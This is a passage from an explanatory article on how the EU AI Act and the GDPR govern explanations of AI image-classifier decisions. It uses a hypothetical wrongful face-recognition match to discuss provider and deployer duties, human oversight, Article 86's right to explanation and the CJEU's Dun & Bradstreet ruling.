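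These figures alone don't show that the explanations did harm. If the imagined ruling was correct, an appeal would have wasted everyone's time and money. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees the explanations as a sign that the court takes people's concerns seriously. The average intention to appeal stayed slightly above the middle of the scale in both groups that received explanations. People who only imagine losing a case may also behave differently from people who have lost one.

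But the role of respect is a reason for concern. If people accept a ruling mainly because someone bothered to explain it, an uninformative explanation might work nearly as well. A placebo group could test this. It would also matter whether explanations discourage the right people. Suppose the police match 100 people wrongly and 100 correctly, and consider two invented explanations:

| | Wrong matches challenged | Correct matches challenged | Total |
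|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Explanation A | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Explanation B | 75 | 45 | 120 |

Explanation A makes people less likely to object, whether or not the match is right. Explanation B helps them decide when to object, but a study that counted only the total number of objections would find no effect. Measuring trust without checking whether the classifier was correct has the same problem.

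Nobody knows whether explanations make wrongly accused people more or less likely to object, because researchers have hardly begun to measure this outside the laboratory. A review in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) identified no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases they sorted, advised on or decided. The evaluations it found were of the people who operate the systems.

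### What EU law requires, and from whom

The EU's AI Act turns parts of the human-centred view into legal duties. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

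In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from August 2027 to August 2028. The three articles most relevant to explanations differ in who must explain what.

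| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | provider | enough information for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | mainly the provider, through the system's design | a system that people can effectively oversee | the same dates |
| 86 | deployer | an explanation to a person whom a decision affects | 2 August 2026, on the wording of Article 113 |

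The date for Article 86 is less certain than the table suggests. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this wording it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that the right to an explanation applies to no systems until December 2027. A transitional rule, which the Future of Privacy Forum dates to August 2030, may also apply to systems intended for public authorities, such as the police.

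Under Article 13, the police would get information about the software's accuracy and limits, but Marta would not. Article 14 protects her only through the people who check the match. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to interpret and override the system and be aware that they may rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in certain law-enforcement and border-control situations. The reason, according to the Act's recitals as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person.

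The second check helps most if it is independent. If each officer would accept 60% of wrong matches, two independent officers would both accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them. But Marta probably looks like the thief to both officers for the same reason, and a convincing heatmap could mislead both in the same way, so the true figure could be close to 60%. On enforcement, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that standards and thresholds work for requirements such as documentation and cybersecurity, but can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

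Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives Marta a right of her own. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An arrest should easily meet these conditions. However, the police might reply that they based the arrest on the officer's judgment rather than the software's output. Other laws can also restrict the right.

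The wording also does not specify whether "main elements" include the score, the threshold and the other candidates. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the information must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, Marta should get all three. Telling her only that "face recognition assisted the investigation" would describe the system's role but give her nothing to dispute.

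### An intelligible explanation in court

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has already ruled on what an explanation must contain under another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its judgment of 27 February 2025, explains that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used and how. Supplying an algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result.

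The court also requires a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which rules out an explanation that is easy to follow but unfaithful. A company can't refuse just because the details are a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

This ruling wouldn't directly help Marta, because a separate directive governs how police handle personal data in criminal investigations. It would matter if a supermarket's software had matched her with a known shoplifter and automatically barred her from the shop. Even then, the court's suggestion about different data suits a credit score better than a face. A customer who learns that €200 more income would have been enough can check or change that figure, but learning that wider-set eyes would not have matched gives Marta nothing to check or change.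 It would be more useful to tell her whether she would still have matched if the photo had been sharper or the lighting different.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, points out that Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Where both Article 86 and the GDPR would cover a decision, the GDPR right applies instead. The GDPR right at issue in the ruling concerns automated decisions, so Article 86 may be more relevant if a security guard checks the match and makes a real decision.

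### Which image classifiers Article 86 covers

Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, so whether it covers a technique depends on the technique's purpose. A bird app, for example, isn't on the list. The European Commission's *Biometrics* classifies software that finds public figures in media archives as remote biometric identification, the same category as the search that found Marta. But searching an archive would rarely lead to a decision with significant effects on anyone, so the right to an explanation would rarely arise. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this category excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, for example to unlock a phone or open an office door.

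Most medical image classifiers fall outside Article 86 too. The National Law Review places AI in medical devices in the product-safety group, whose duties start in August 2028. A melanoma classifier in that group is high-risk, and its provider will have to give the clinic information under Article 13, but Article 86 doesn't entitle the patient to an explanation from the clinic. The main exception is emergency triage, which Annex III lists separately, so Article 86 could cover a classifier that helps decide which emergency patient a doctor sees first. For an ordinary diagnosis, the GDPR is unlikely to entitle the patient to an explanation either, because a dermatologist normally makes the decision. The patient would have to rely on national rules about informed consent, which may require the doctor to explain the diagnosis and treatment but not necessarily what the classifier contributed.
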